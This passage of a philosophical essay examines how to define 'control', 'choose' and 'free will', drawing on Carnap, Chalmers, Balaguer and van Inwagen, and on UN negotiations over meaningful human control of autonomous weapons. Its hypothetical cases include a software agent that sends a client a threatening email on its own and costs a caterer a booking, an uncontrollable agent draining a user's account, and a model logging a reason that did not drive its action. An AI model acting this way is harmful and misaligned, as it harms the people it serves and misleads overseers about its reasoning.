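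Kalman's definition of "controllable" doesn't draw the same complaint, because it answers the question control engineers have, which is whether some input will take a system to the state they want. People who ask whether something is an agent may have different questions, such as whether they can leave a program running overnight or whether a cell does anything for its own sake. A definition that answers one of these is unlikely to answer the other.

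## The case for choosing a definition by its purpose

Control engineers agree on what "controllable" means because they agree on what they need the word for. Some philosophers think Ann and Ben should likewise stop asking what "control" really means and choose a definition that suits their purpose, even if nobody has used the word that way before.

### Carnap's four requirements

Rudolf Carnap set out this method, explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples was the vague everyday concept "warm", which scientists replaced with "temperature". A kitchen may feel warm to someone who has just come in from the snow and cool to someone who has been standing at the oven, but a thermometer shows them both the same temperature. An engineer can build a thermostat that switches at 19 degrees, but "warm" is too vague to set a switching point.

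Carnap had four requirements for the new concept:

- *Similarity*: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though it may differ a good deal in the rest.
- *Exactness*: its rules of use are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people state many general truths, such as laws of nature or theorems.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

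According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the old one, and the other three requirements make the replacement worthwhile. These requirements can conflict. For example, a metal railing can feel colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, so "temperature" departs from how people use "cold", which makes it more useful to physicists.

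### Two definitions of "control"

Suppose a landlord sets the thermostat in a rented flat to 30 degrees to dry some fresh plaster, locks the cover and goes abroad. The tenant is away too, and her orchids, which he had walked past on his way out, die of the heat. An insurer wants to know who should pay for them. A heating engineer wants to know what the temperature in the flat will be next week. They might define control like this:

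- *Control for liability*: a person controls an outcome if she knew or should have known that it might happen, and could have prevented it at reasonable cost.
- *Control for prediction*: something controls a quantity if, under stated conditions, it responds whenever the quantity leaves a stated range and brings it back within a stated time.

The thermostat controls the temperature by the engineer's definition, because it lights the furnace and warms the flat whenever it cools to 29 degrees. The landlord doesn't, since he is away and doesn't respond to the temperature. By the insurer's definition, however, the landlord controlled what happened to the orchids. The word "person" in that definition excludes the thermostat regardless of what it does, but that does no harm here because the insurer is looking for someone who can pay.

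Suppose the landlord had left the thermostat at 20 degrees, and a contact stuck while he was away, so the furnace ran all week. Under the engineer's definition, nothing controlled the temperature, but under the insurer's, the landlord still controlled the outcome if the thermostat had been sticking all winter and he hadn't bothered to replace it.

| Requirement | Control for liability | Control for prediction |
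|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Good for people ("it was under his control"), but drops "the thermostat controls the temperature" | Good for devices, but drops "the landlord controls the heating" while he is away |
| Exactness | Fair: people will argue about "reasonable cost" and "should have known" | High: anyone with a thermometer and a clock can check |
| Fruitfulness | Supports general rules about who pays, but no forecasts | Supports forecasts, but no rules about who pays |
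| Simplicity | Two conditions, one of them about what somebody knew | One condition, with some numbers to fill in |

The engineer's definition seems to meet Carnap's requirements better, partly because he wrote them for scientists. He measured a concept's fruitfulness by the general statements it helps us formulate, such as laws and theorems, and a rule about who pays for dead orchids is neither. If we instead measure fruitfulness by how well a concept serves its own purpose, each definition is better than the other for the purpose it was made for. The engineer's definition would serve an insurer badly, for example, because it would make the thermostat liable for the orchids.

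Researchers sometimes work this way without mentioning Carnap. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) asked whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do. For that purpose, they required an agent to model the world, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, a woman deciding whether to walk to campus puts the chance of rain at 0.8, the disutility of getting wet at 10 and the value of exercise at 5. Walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. Comparing actions requires copying the model, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so they conclude that a purely quantum system can't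 be an agent in this sense.

A thermostat isn't an agent in this sense either. Adlam and her colleagues say that there is no single correct notion of agency and that other fields may need different ones, so they don't present this as a discovery about thermostats. This makes their position easier to defend than that of researchers who adjust a definition until it excludes thermostats. It also limits what they have shown, since their argument doesn't count against a biologist who calls a cell an agent because it maintains itself.

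### Decisions instead of discoveries

In *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964), Hilary Putnam imagined robots that obey the same psychological laws as people and talk about their sensations as we do. He argued that we could not work out whether such a robot was conscious from the facts about it or from the present meaning of "conscious", so we would have to decide whether to treat it as a fellow member of our linguistic community. He favored calling it conscious, because he thought that discriminating against someone for having hard body parts was as silly as discriminating against someone for their skin color.

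Putnam's claim is hard to accept for consciousness, because whether a robot is in pain doesn't depend on what we decide to say. By 1967 Putnam himself was arguing, as an empirical hypothesis, that pain is a functional state. His earlier claim is more plausible for "choose". Once Ann and Ben know everything that happens inside the software agent, including whether it is conscious, it isn't clear what else they could discover that would tell them whether it chose. If they know only what is in the log, they may still have relevant facts to discover.

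In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), the American philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguished asking what people mean by "woman" from asking what the point of having the concept is and which concept would serve that point best. Her own purpose was to identify and fight injustice, so she defined women, roughly, as people whom a society subordinates because it takes their bodies to show a female role in reproduction. On this definition, if feminism succeeded there would be no women left, though there would be as many females as before. Haslanger accepted this consequence and even hoped for it. It sounds absurd to most speakers, but she wasn't trying to describe how they use the word.

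Manuel Vargas applies the same approach to free will in *Building Better Beings* (2013) and earlier work. He thinks many people believe in a power to choose that determinism would rule out, so he grants Harris's complaint that compatibilists leave out something people believed in. But he doesn't conclude that nobody is free. He asks what we need the concept for, and answers that we use it when we praise and blame each other, and that this practice is worth having because it makes us better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. He therefore redefines free will as what people need for this practice, the capacity to recognize moral considerations and respond to them.

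One objection is that this makes blame a kind of training, in which we blame the thief because it does some good, whether or not he deserves it. Vargas answers that the good effects justify the practice as a whole, not each act of blame. Within the practice, a thief deserves blame if he had the capacity and stole anyway, even if blaming him will change nothing. This won't satisfy someone who thinks only an undetermined choice could make a person deserve to suffer. But unlike Dennett, Vargas never claims that such a person has misunderstood what "free will" ordinarily means.

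### Changing the question

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, objected to Carnap's method in an essay that appeared in 1963. He compared it to handing a textbook on physiology to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. The book may be excellent, but it answers a question that the man didn't ask. For Strawson, philosophical puzzles about everyday concepts come from how those concepts work, so replacing a concept leaves the puzzle where it was. (Jackson's charge of changing the subject is a close relative.)

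Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but often worse at them than a specialized tool. This is a good defense of explication in science, but Strawson hadn't denied that scientists need special tools. Michael Prinzing gives a better reply in *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018), arguing that a revised concept is still about the same thing if it keeps the old concept's function. Similarly, a mechanical pump can replace a heart if it moves the blood, even though it is made of a different material.

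It is hard to say what a concept's function is. Herman Cappelen, a critic of this reply, suspects that the only function "salmon" reliably has is to let us talk about salmon, which doesn't help anyone who wants to revise the concept. "Control" seems to have at least two functions, since people use it both to predict what a thing will do and to find out who is answerable for it. The insurer's definition keeps the second function but loses most of the first. If Ben was worried about who is answerable, the insurer, but not the engineer, can fairly tell him that she has answered his question.

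So the reply works for people who want to do something with the answer, but not everyone does. A driver who lies awake after a crash, wondering whether she could have done otherwise, may have no further use for the answer. Telling her that another concept of "could" is better for assigning praise and blame would not comfort her.

### Borders and clusters

If definitions serve purposes, we may seem free to draw them wherever we like. The American blogger Scott Alexander came close to saying this in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He imagines telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon's word for sea creatures includes whales, which suits him because he uses it to decide which officials should deal with an animal, and whales need the officials with boats. Alexander thinks Solomon has made no mistake. He compares categories to national borders,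 which people can draw for many reasons, and mentions a tomb inside Syria that counted as Turkish soil. He argues that if states can make such an exception to honor a dead man, we can make one for people's happiness and call transgender people by the gender they identify with.

Zack Davis objected to the general principle in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). We use categories to infer what we haven't seen from what we have, which works because properties cluster. An animal with feathers, for example, probably also has a beak and lays eggs. We can decide which properties we care about, but once we have, the world determines which things resemble each other in those respects. Davis grants that a political map may leave out all the mountains, but he objects to leaving Mount Everest off a map of mountains because the mapmaker's sister died climbing it and the mapmaker doesn't want to be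 reminded.

Davis is right about categories that people use for prediction. If Ann called every device in a white plastic case a "controller", she couldn't use the word to predict the temperature. But some categories also confer a status, and the comparison with borders suits those better. The land under the tomb was Turkish because diplomats agreed that it was, so it would be odd to say they had put the border in the wrong place. Liability is partly like this, since lawmakers can make landlords liable for heat damage just by deciding to.

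Even then, the label leads people to expect things. Suppose a company writes in its terms that its software agent is "under the user's control at all times", and defines this to mean that the user once clicked "I accept". The company can define its terms, and perhaps shift some of the liability. But a customer who reads the phrase will expect to be able to stop the program, and she may find out that she can't only after it has emptied her account. Davis warns against this kind of boundary, which serves its author by misleading everyone else.

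### Reworking responsibility

Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler apply the method to machines in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (2022). Their subject is the "responsibility gap", a problem that Andreas Matthias raised in 2004. If a machine keeps learning once it is in use, its makers can't predict what it will do. They may then lack the control over its actions that we normally require to hold someone responsible. The machine isn't a fit target for blame either, so perhaps nobody is responsible for any harm it causes.

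Philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gap is real. Himmelreich and Köhler argue that part of this dispute is about what "responsibility" means, and that studying the machines more carefully won't settle that part. They recommend asking why the concept matters to us and comparing the available versions by how well they serve that purpose.

Suppose a software agent pays a restaurant bill twice, in a way that none of its developers foresaw. If we want a concept of responsibility mainly to make people take care, we have good reason to call a developer responsible if she could have required confirmation before a second payment. If we want to identify people who deserve to suffer for what they did, she may not qualify, and there may be a gap where nobody is responsible. The choice affects real people, so "it depends what you mean" isn't an adequate answer. But we risk choosing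 a definition that closes the gap merely because we dislike it. A concept under which someone is always responsible would be useful to prosecutors, but it would be a poor concept of responsibility if it included people who couldn't have done anything to prevent the harm.

### Meaningful human control

The largest attempt to choose a definition by its purpose concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that every attack should be under "meaningful human control". The phrase spread quickly, partly because nobody had defined it precisely.

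Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say in 2018, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted a kind of control that would leave somebody answerable, and they adapted a compatibilist theory on which people control their actions when they respond to reasons and the process that produces the action is their own. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
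- *Tracing*: its behavior leads back to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold her responsible for it.

A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching fast fails the tracking condition if its officers want to stop missiles and spare airliners, because it can't tell them apart. It would still fail if a sailor had to press a button before each shot but saw only a dot on a screen. If nobody had explained the gun's limits to the sailor or anyone else in charge of it, it would fail the tracing condition too. A better gun could meet both conditions without anyone touching it. This definition departs from the everyday idea that controlling a machine requires being able to intervene, but it serves the stated purpose better than requiring a button press would. Its weak point is exactness, since the conditions don't specify what to do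 when the designer's moral reasons and the commander's differ, or how well a system must respond to such reasons.

Diplomats have found it even harder to be exact. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so opponents can block an agreement, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Germany, Brazil and the United Kingdom among the supporters of the new phrase. It reports that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase, and that Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". In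 March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of part of the group's last session, where the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". It shows what delegates thought depended on the order. Israel's delegate said the old phrase encouraged people to think a human must supervise the weapon continuously. The British delegate supported the change because human mechanisms are only one of the ways a state controls its forces and their equipment. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, since an air defense system may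 have only seconds to respond. Panama wanted to keep human control so that courts could tell who was responsible for a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, which needn't mean controlling the weapon directly.

The ICRC's version is close to the insurer's definition because it depends on what people can anticipate and limit. The version Israel and Singapore feared is closer to the everyday idea of a hand on the switch. The delegations therefore disagreed about substance as well as wording, and a phrase that each could read in its own way didn't remove the disagreement.

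On 4 September 2026, the group adopted by consensus a report that includes the phrase "control and human judgement". Turkey had already said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and to require no constant direct control. The report defines the weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target and kill without an operator's intervention. The chair explained that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its makers designed it for.

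That should stop makers from escaping the rules by describing their product differently, but it may make the definition too broad. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery wouldn't have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording covers components "operating together", so a sensor in a military network might count just because it could contribute to targeting. States might then have to review it legally as they would a new weapon. Sari isn't sure that anyone intended this.

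In October the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to back a call to negotiate further rules. Russia, the United States and Israel voted against it. But the treaty's review conference in November agreed only to continue the work for another two years, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. It gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes to Russia blocking formal negotiations. A few days before the conference ended, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase the experts had given up.

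### Who sets the purpose

Haslanger asks what we want a concept for, which assumes a shared purpose, and the states in Geneva didn't have one. A state that builds autonomous weapons wants a definition of control that its weapons already meet, and a state that expects to be attacked with them doesn't. We can use Carnap's requirements to judge which definition is better for a given purpose, but not to decide whose purpose should prevail.

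Even a definition with a good purpose can harm the people it was meant to help. Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that Haslanger's definition of "woman" leaves out some trans women, because other people don't see them as female and so don't subordinate them *as* women. Haslanger meant her definition to help fight injustice, and Jenkins argued that this exclusion was itself an injustice. Jenkins could make this objection only because Haslanger had stated her purpose. A definition is harder to challenge in this way when its author claims to be reporting what a word really means, even if the author had an interest in the result.

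Stating the purpose doesn't settle a conflict of interests, but it helps people see that they have one. It might also show that they don't need to share a word. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control "or context-appropriate human judgment and control", and said that the characterization mattered more than the term. That is sensible when everyone can read the characterization. When only the word will reach the public, people have good reason to fight over it. (Philosophers call such a fight a metalinguistic negotiation when people carry it on by using the word itself.)

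If one party writes the definition and another bears the consequences, the second should have some say in it. The tenant didn't help write the insurer's definition, for example, and "at reasonable cost" may mean reasonable for landlords. This is a claim about fairness and doesn't follow from anything in Carnap.

### The three cases

If Ann wants to know how warm the room will be, she is right to say that the thermostat controls the temperature, but it doesn't control anything in the sense she needs for deciding who should pay for the orchids. It's hard to think of any purpose for which she needs to say that it *chooses* to light the furnace, because the word would add nothing to what she can learn from the wiring diagram.

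For most purposes, the diner counts as having chosen the soup. The restaurant needs to know whether to charge her for it, and for that it's enough that she understood the menu and nobody forced her, whether or not determinism is true. Galen Strawson had a different purpose. He explained true responsibility as the kind that would make it just to send someone to hell, and a judgment that serious probably calls for a very demanding definition.

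Several answers about the software agent are good, each for a different purpose. A user deciding whether to give it access to her bank account should think of it as choosing its tools, because that reminds her that nobody will tell it which one to use. For Adlam and colleagues' purpose, it is an agent only if it models the results of both tools and compares them, and it could send a sum to a calculator without doing that. If it gets the bill wrong, whoever is deciding on compensation should ask which people could have prevented the error. Lawmakers could also give programs some legal powers without treating them as moral agents because, as Fourie argues, an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it isn't a moral agent.

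Ann and Ben can therefore both be right about whether the program chooses its tools, as long as each says what purpose their definition of "chooses" serves. But suppose Ann persuades the user that the program chooses its tools, and the program's developer then tells the user that whoever chooses is to blame. The developer has taken a word defined for one purpose and used it for another, and Ben is right to object.

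## The case that nothing turns on the word

Ann and Ben could have avoided this trouble by telling the user what the program does with a request, what would make it do something else and who will be held responsible for its mistakes, without saying that it "chooses". Some philosophers think that these facts are all anyone needs to know about such a case, and that people who agree on them should stop arguing about the word.

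### Barring the word

Chalmers turns this idea into a procedure he calls the method of elimination. Two people can use it when they disagree about a sentence and suspect that the only problem is one of its words.

1. They stop using that word, and any other word that both accept as a synonym for it.
2. They look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about in the first place.
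3. If they find one, they argue about that instead. If it also contains a suspicious word, they bar that one too and look again.
4. If they find none, their dispute was verbal, unless they have simply run out of words for what divides them.

People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can usually quickly find a fact they dispute, such as whether he stabbed his wife. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may still agree about its size, its orbit and everything else astronomers have measured.

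The second step needs care because people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others. Chalmers's rough test is whether settling if the new sentence is true, either way, would also settle the old one. He excludes sentences that would do this only by settling what the word means. If two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, and both accept the president of their society as the authority on the word "planet", they can end their dispute by asking her without learning anything about Pluto.

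The method can also show that people who seem to agree don't. A user and a developer may both say that the program chose the calculator. The user may mean that it thought the matter over, while the developer means only that nobody had written a rule for that request. They will discover the difference when they have to restate their claims without the word "chose".

Others had recommended similar methods before Chalmers. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, in *Interpretation and Preciseness* (1953), called one sentence a *precization* of another if it rules out at least one reasonable interpretation of the original and adds no new ones. "The program called the tool whose description best matched the request" may be a precization of "the program chose the calculator". Naess also pointed out that a speaker may not have had any of the more precise versions in mind. If Ben asks Ann which one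 she meant, she may truthfully answer that she hadn't thought about it.

Yudkowsky's version, in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), is named after a party game in which players describe a thing without using its name or the most obvious related words. Without the word "sound", Albert and Barry can say only that the tree in the empty forest makes pressure waves and that nobody hears it, and they agree on both points. Yudkowsky recommends trying this before defining the word, which seems wise because people who define a word go on using it, and its old associations tend to come back.

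### Freedom with subscripts

For disputes about what something is, Chalmers has a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. The parties replace the disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's definition. In his example about free will, the ability to do what one wants becomes *freedom₁*, and the ability to ultimately originate one's choices becomes *freedom₂*.

A compatibilist and an incompatibilist can agree that the diner had freedom₁, and that she lacked freedom₂ if determinism is true. To find out whether they still disagree, they have to look for another claim about freedom₁ or freedom₂ that one accepts and the other rejects. If one thinks moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other doesn't, they have a real dispute about what responsibility requires. But if they agree that freedom₁ has some value and is enough for a weaker kind of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would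 be worth much more if anyone had it, they were only arguing about the word "freedom".

They may say they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom, but Chalmers finds it hard to see what could depend on this. If they want to know which one English speakers mean, they can ask a linguist. Even if someone offered a prize for the right answer, they could win it by finding out how people use the word. He compares this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle, which is usually just as pointless. But if an asteroid's path depended on the particle, linguistics couldn't tell us whether the asteroid was going to hit the earth.

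People who care about free will may still feel that Chalmers has left something out. If so, they should try to describe it in other words, since that would give them the sort of sentence they were looking for.

### The caterer's email

Suppose a caterer gives a software agent access to her mailbox and asks it to deal with a client who she thinks hasn't paid. The agent drafts two emails, a polite reminder and a threat of legal action, and sends the threat. The client, who had paid the day before, cancels a $4,000 wedding booking. Ann says the agent chose to send the email, and Ben says it didn't choose anything.

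They agree to bar "choose", "decide" and "agent", along with obvious substitutes such as "pick". These questions are left:

| Question | Kind | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program send the threat because of some comparison between the two drafts? | Factual | Change the drafts and run it again |
| Would other instructions have changed what it sent? | Factual | Add "ask me before you send anything" and run it again |
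| Would it send the same email again, given the same input, settings and random numbers? | Factual | Ann and Ben already agree that it would |
| Did the program feel anything? | Factual, on most views | No agreed test |
| Who should pay for the lost wedding? | Moral, and partly legal | Argue about what people owe each other |
| If we knew all of this, would we still need to know whether it *really* chose? | Empty, unless someone can say what is missing | None |

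Ann and Ben may have to repeat the procedure for the first question, because they could both say that the program "compared" the drafts but mean different things. If they bar "compare" as well, they can ask whether the program had written both drafts before it sent one, and whether it would have sent the other if their order had been reversed. If it always sends whichever draft comes last, Ann has to give up the idea that the letters' content made any difference. The log may include the sentence "A firmer letter is more likely to get a result." That doesn't prove that firmness made a difference, since a language model can write down a reason that had no influence on what it did. A better test is to run the program a hundred times with the extra instruction and a hundred times without it. If it sends the threat 70 times without the instruction and twice with it, the instruction clearly matters.

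In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly divide up the larger question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, asking what the models represent internally and how they are disposed to act. For the caterer's program, the questions are whether anything inside it stood for the unpaid bill, and whether it would also try to get her money in other ways if email failed. Researchers can investigate both without first agreeing on what a mind is. But philosophers have several competing theories of what makes an internal state a *representation*, so we may have to drop that word too.

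Who should pay is important, but it may be separate from the dispute about "chose". Ann can say that the program chose to send the email and that its developer should pay, just as a dog's owner pays for what the dog destroys. In that case, agreeing about the money wouldn't bring her and Ben closer on the word. But Ben may have been resisting the word only because he thought it would excuse the developer from paying. If Ann assures him that it won't, he may stop caring whether the program chose.

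They have even less to argue about with the thermostat. They already agree on what makes it switch, that it feels nothing and that it can't owe anyone money. If they still disagree about whether it chooses to light the furnace, they almost certainly disagree only about what "chooses" means.

### Submarines and quasi-beliefs

In a 1984 lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that fish swim and submarines don't, while Russian speakers use the same verb for swimmers and ships. Russian speakers don't know anything more about submarines as a result. A naval engineer needs to know how fast and how deep a submarine can go, and deciding whether it "swims" won't help her find out.

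The comparison with submarines and swimming works well for words that describe only what a thing does, but less well for "think" if thinking has to be conscious. Someone could then know everything about how a machine behaves and still not know whether it thinks, whereas someone who knows how a submarine moves has no further fact to discover about whether it swims.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers has since proposed a way to talk about language models without waiting for an answer to that question. He describes the models that people interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that it is raining if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretivist philosophers think this is all there is to believing something. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*,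 points out that Chalmers's definition is the same as theirs, except that he offers it as a stipulation about a new word and not as a theory of belief, so it implies nothing about whether the models really believe anything. Congdon finds the new words useful, and would say that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, quasi-believes that animal welfare is important and, after a recent incident, that it seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

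By this definition McCarthy's thermostat presumably has three quasi-beliefs, and Searle could agree without changing his position. The term is meant to allow such agreement, but for the same reason it doesn't tell us much. To predict what Claude will do, we would need to know how stable its quasi-beliefs are and whether they affect its behavior in many situations or only a few. We can usually interpret the same behavior in more than one way, so we also need rules for choosing between interpretations. And readers may take "quasi-belief" to mean a fake belief, although Chalmers leaves open whether the models also have real ones.

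### A planet called Wilma

In *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, Balaguer argues that we can't learn anything important about how people make decisions by working out what "free will" means. He imagines that astronomers have found an object called Wilma beyond Pluto and know its size, its orbit and what it is made of. Two linguists disagree about what "planet" means, and Wilma is a planet under only one of their definitions. Balaguer counts Pluto as the ninth planet, so whether "There is a tenth planet" is true depends on which linguist is right. But the linguists aren't doing astronomy, and the astronomers' work on Wilma is finished.

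He treats free will the same way. To find out whether people have it, we would need to know which kinds of freedom people have and which kind "free will" refers to, but only the first question is about people. One kind, from David Hume, is roughly Chalmers's freedom₁. Another, from Harry Frankfurt, is the ability to control which of one's desires one acts on. People have a third kind, which Balaguer calls L-freedom, if they make some decisions that nothing beforehand determined, and they author and control those decisions partly *because* nothing determined them. Whether the diner had L-freedom when she ordered the soup is an open question about what happened in her head.

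The dispute about compatibilism is then only about which kind of freedom "free will" means, since the first two kinds are obviously possible if determinism is true and L-freedom obviously isn't. Balaguer points out that someone could consistently believe both that people are L-free and that compatibilism is true, if "free will" turned out to mean one of the other two kinds.

An obvious objection is that we need to know what free will is before we can look for it, which was the point of Jackson's wanted poster. Balaguer agrees that inventing definitions is useful, because each new one gives us something else to look for, but he denies that we need to know which one is correct. A bounty hunter with twelve posters can look for all twelve men without knowing which one the sheriff had in mind.

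Balaguer then takes a much bolder step. We could define a kind of responsibility for each kind of freedom, so that responsibility₁ requires freedom₁, and so on. If we knew which kinds of freedom people have, we would also know which kinds of responsibility they have. He thinks we would then have nothing left to discover about people, including whether it is fair to blame them, because each kind of responsibility comes with its own kind of fairness. Asking which kind is *really* fair would just be asking what people ordinarily mean by "fair".

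This is hard to accept. Suppose a judge knows that a thief had freedom₁ but not freedom₂. She can conclude that sending him to prison would be fair₁ and unfair₂, but she still has to decide whether to send him there, and it would be strange to decide that by consulting a dictionary.

### When the words run out

Chalmers has a different explanation for why the judge is stuck. If a language's only predicate were "tall", two people who barred the word could not describe their disagreement, even if it were real. He thinks the same thing can happen with a few of the most basic words in English, despite its much larger vocabulary.

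Chalmers's main example is a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. They can replace "right" with "right₁" and "right₂", and then they will disagree about whether people ought to do what is right₁. If they also bar "ought" and every other moral word, they may be unable to state any remaining disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have then reached a *bedrock* concept, one so basic that we can't explain disagreements about it in simpler terms, so he doesn't conclude that they were only arguing about words. His other candidates for bedrock concepts include consciousness and existence.

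If he is right, "Who should pay for the lost wedding?" is still a real question even if Ann and Ben can't restate it without words like "should". Balaguer could reply that the two mean different things by "should". But they can't settle the matter by agreeing that the developer should₁ pay and the caterer should₂, because somebody has to bear the loss.

Whether the program felt anything may also be a bedrock question, but philosophers disagree. Dennett thinks that once we know what a system can notice, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks there is more to find out. So Ann and Ben can't always tell by barring words whether a question is factual or empty. Sometimes they would first have to settle a large part of the philosophy of mind.

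People could easily abuse the idea of bedrock by claiming that any word they favor is too basic to explain. Chalmers thinks this claim is rarely justified. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car, nobody would suspect a deep disagreement. But he admits that he has no foolproof test for bedrock words, and that some philosophers would count "free" as one.

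Someone might say the same about "choose". We could then ask what they would still not know if they knew everything else about the diner, including what the diner felt and deserved. Chisholm's answer is that they might not know whether the diner herself had caused the event in her brain. That is a claim about causation, and Chisholm can make it without the word "choose". Searle can likewise ask whether the program's symbols mean anything to it. Ben's objection to saying that the thermostat chooses doesn't seem to rest on anything similar.

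### Able to do otherwise

Peter van Inwagen thinks that philosophers should stop using the phrase "free will", but that the problem they use it for will remain. According to van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people who say that Sally signed a contract "of her own free will" mean only that nobody threatened her. When they read in a newspaper that free will is an illusion, they think they understand, but the phrase means hardly anything to them, much like "energy" in an advertisement for acupuncture. In the 1960s philosophers used it as an abbreviation, so that acting freely meant doing something when one could have done otherwise. Later philosophers mistook the abbreviation for a theory and tried to improve it, for example by adding that a free person must be ultimately responsible for what she does. The phrase no longer has a single meaning. Bailey, in *Papers by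 Peter van Inwagen*, lists a 2017 paper whose title replaces some of the letters in "free will" with asterisks.

Van Inwagen used to be more optimistic about the phrase "free will". Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes his earlier view that compatibilists and libertarians (incompatibilists who think we have free will) believe in "one and the same thing", the ability to do otherwise. The article dismisses this as word jugglery, because the two sides have different models of how free will works. But people can have different theories of the same thing. In the nineteenth century, some doctors thought bad air caused cholera and others blamed the water, but they were talking about the same disease. Van Inwagen himself now raises a better objection, that many philosophers no longer use "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise.

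He replaces the old problem with two new ones, neither of which contains the word "free". Suppose someone is deciding between two courses of action. If determinism is true, can she be able to take the first and also able to take the second? And if nobody is ever able to take each of the actions they are deciding between, has anything ever been anyone's fault?

Van Inwagen says "able to" because "could have" is ambiguous. A politician might tell a colleague "You could have ended my career" because the colleague had spoken carelessly to the press and nearly caused a scandal, or because the colleague knew about his secret bank account and kept quiet. In the first case he means that his career might have ended, and in the second that the colleague had the power to end it. Van Inwagen thinks this ambiguity misled Dennett, who took incompatibilists to start from the claim that responsible people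 could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. According to van Inwagen, incompatibilists started only from the premise that such people were *able* to act differently, and hoped to prove that they *might* have done so in exactly the same circumstances.

Balaguer would presumably want to bar "able" next. He thinks the best-known argument for incompatibilism always contains some such phrase, and that the argument is sound if we read the phrase as incompatibilists do but not if we read it as compatibilists do. Let us say the diner was able₁ to order the fish if she would have ordered it had she wanted to, and able₂ to order it if she could have done so with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Both sides can accept that if determinism is true, she was able₁ to order the fish but not able₂.

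Van Inwagen's second problem is harder to get rid of. Henry promised to feed a neighbor's cat and didn't, and the cat starved. This is Henry's fault only if there was something he should have done, and van Inwagen argues that Henry ought to have fed the cat only if he was able to. People who agree on every fact about Henry can disagree about whether being able₁ was enough, and they are disagreeing about what we can fairly demand of him. Balaguer is right that we wouldn't learn anything new about how Henry makes decisions by settling this. But we would learn whether to blame him, and we couldn't find that out just by studying how English speakers use "able".

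### Was Secretariat an athlete?

People sometimes keep arguing about a word even when they all know what the others mean by it. In 1999 the American sports channel ESPN ranked the greatest athletes of the twentieth century and put Secretariat, a racehorse, in 35th place. The philosopher Peter Ludlow later described a radio argument about whether Secretariat was an athlete. The people arguing knew that he was a horse and had won many races.

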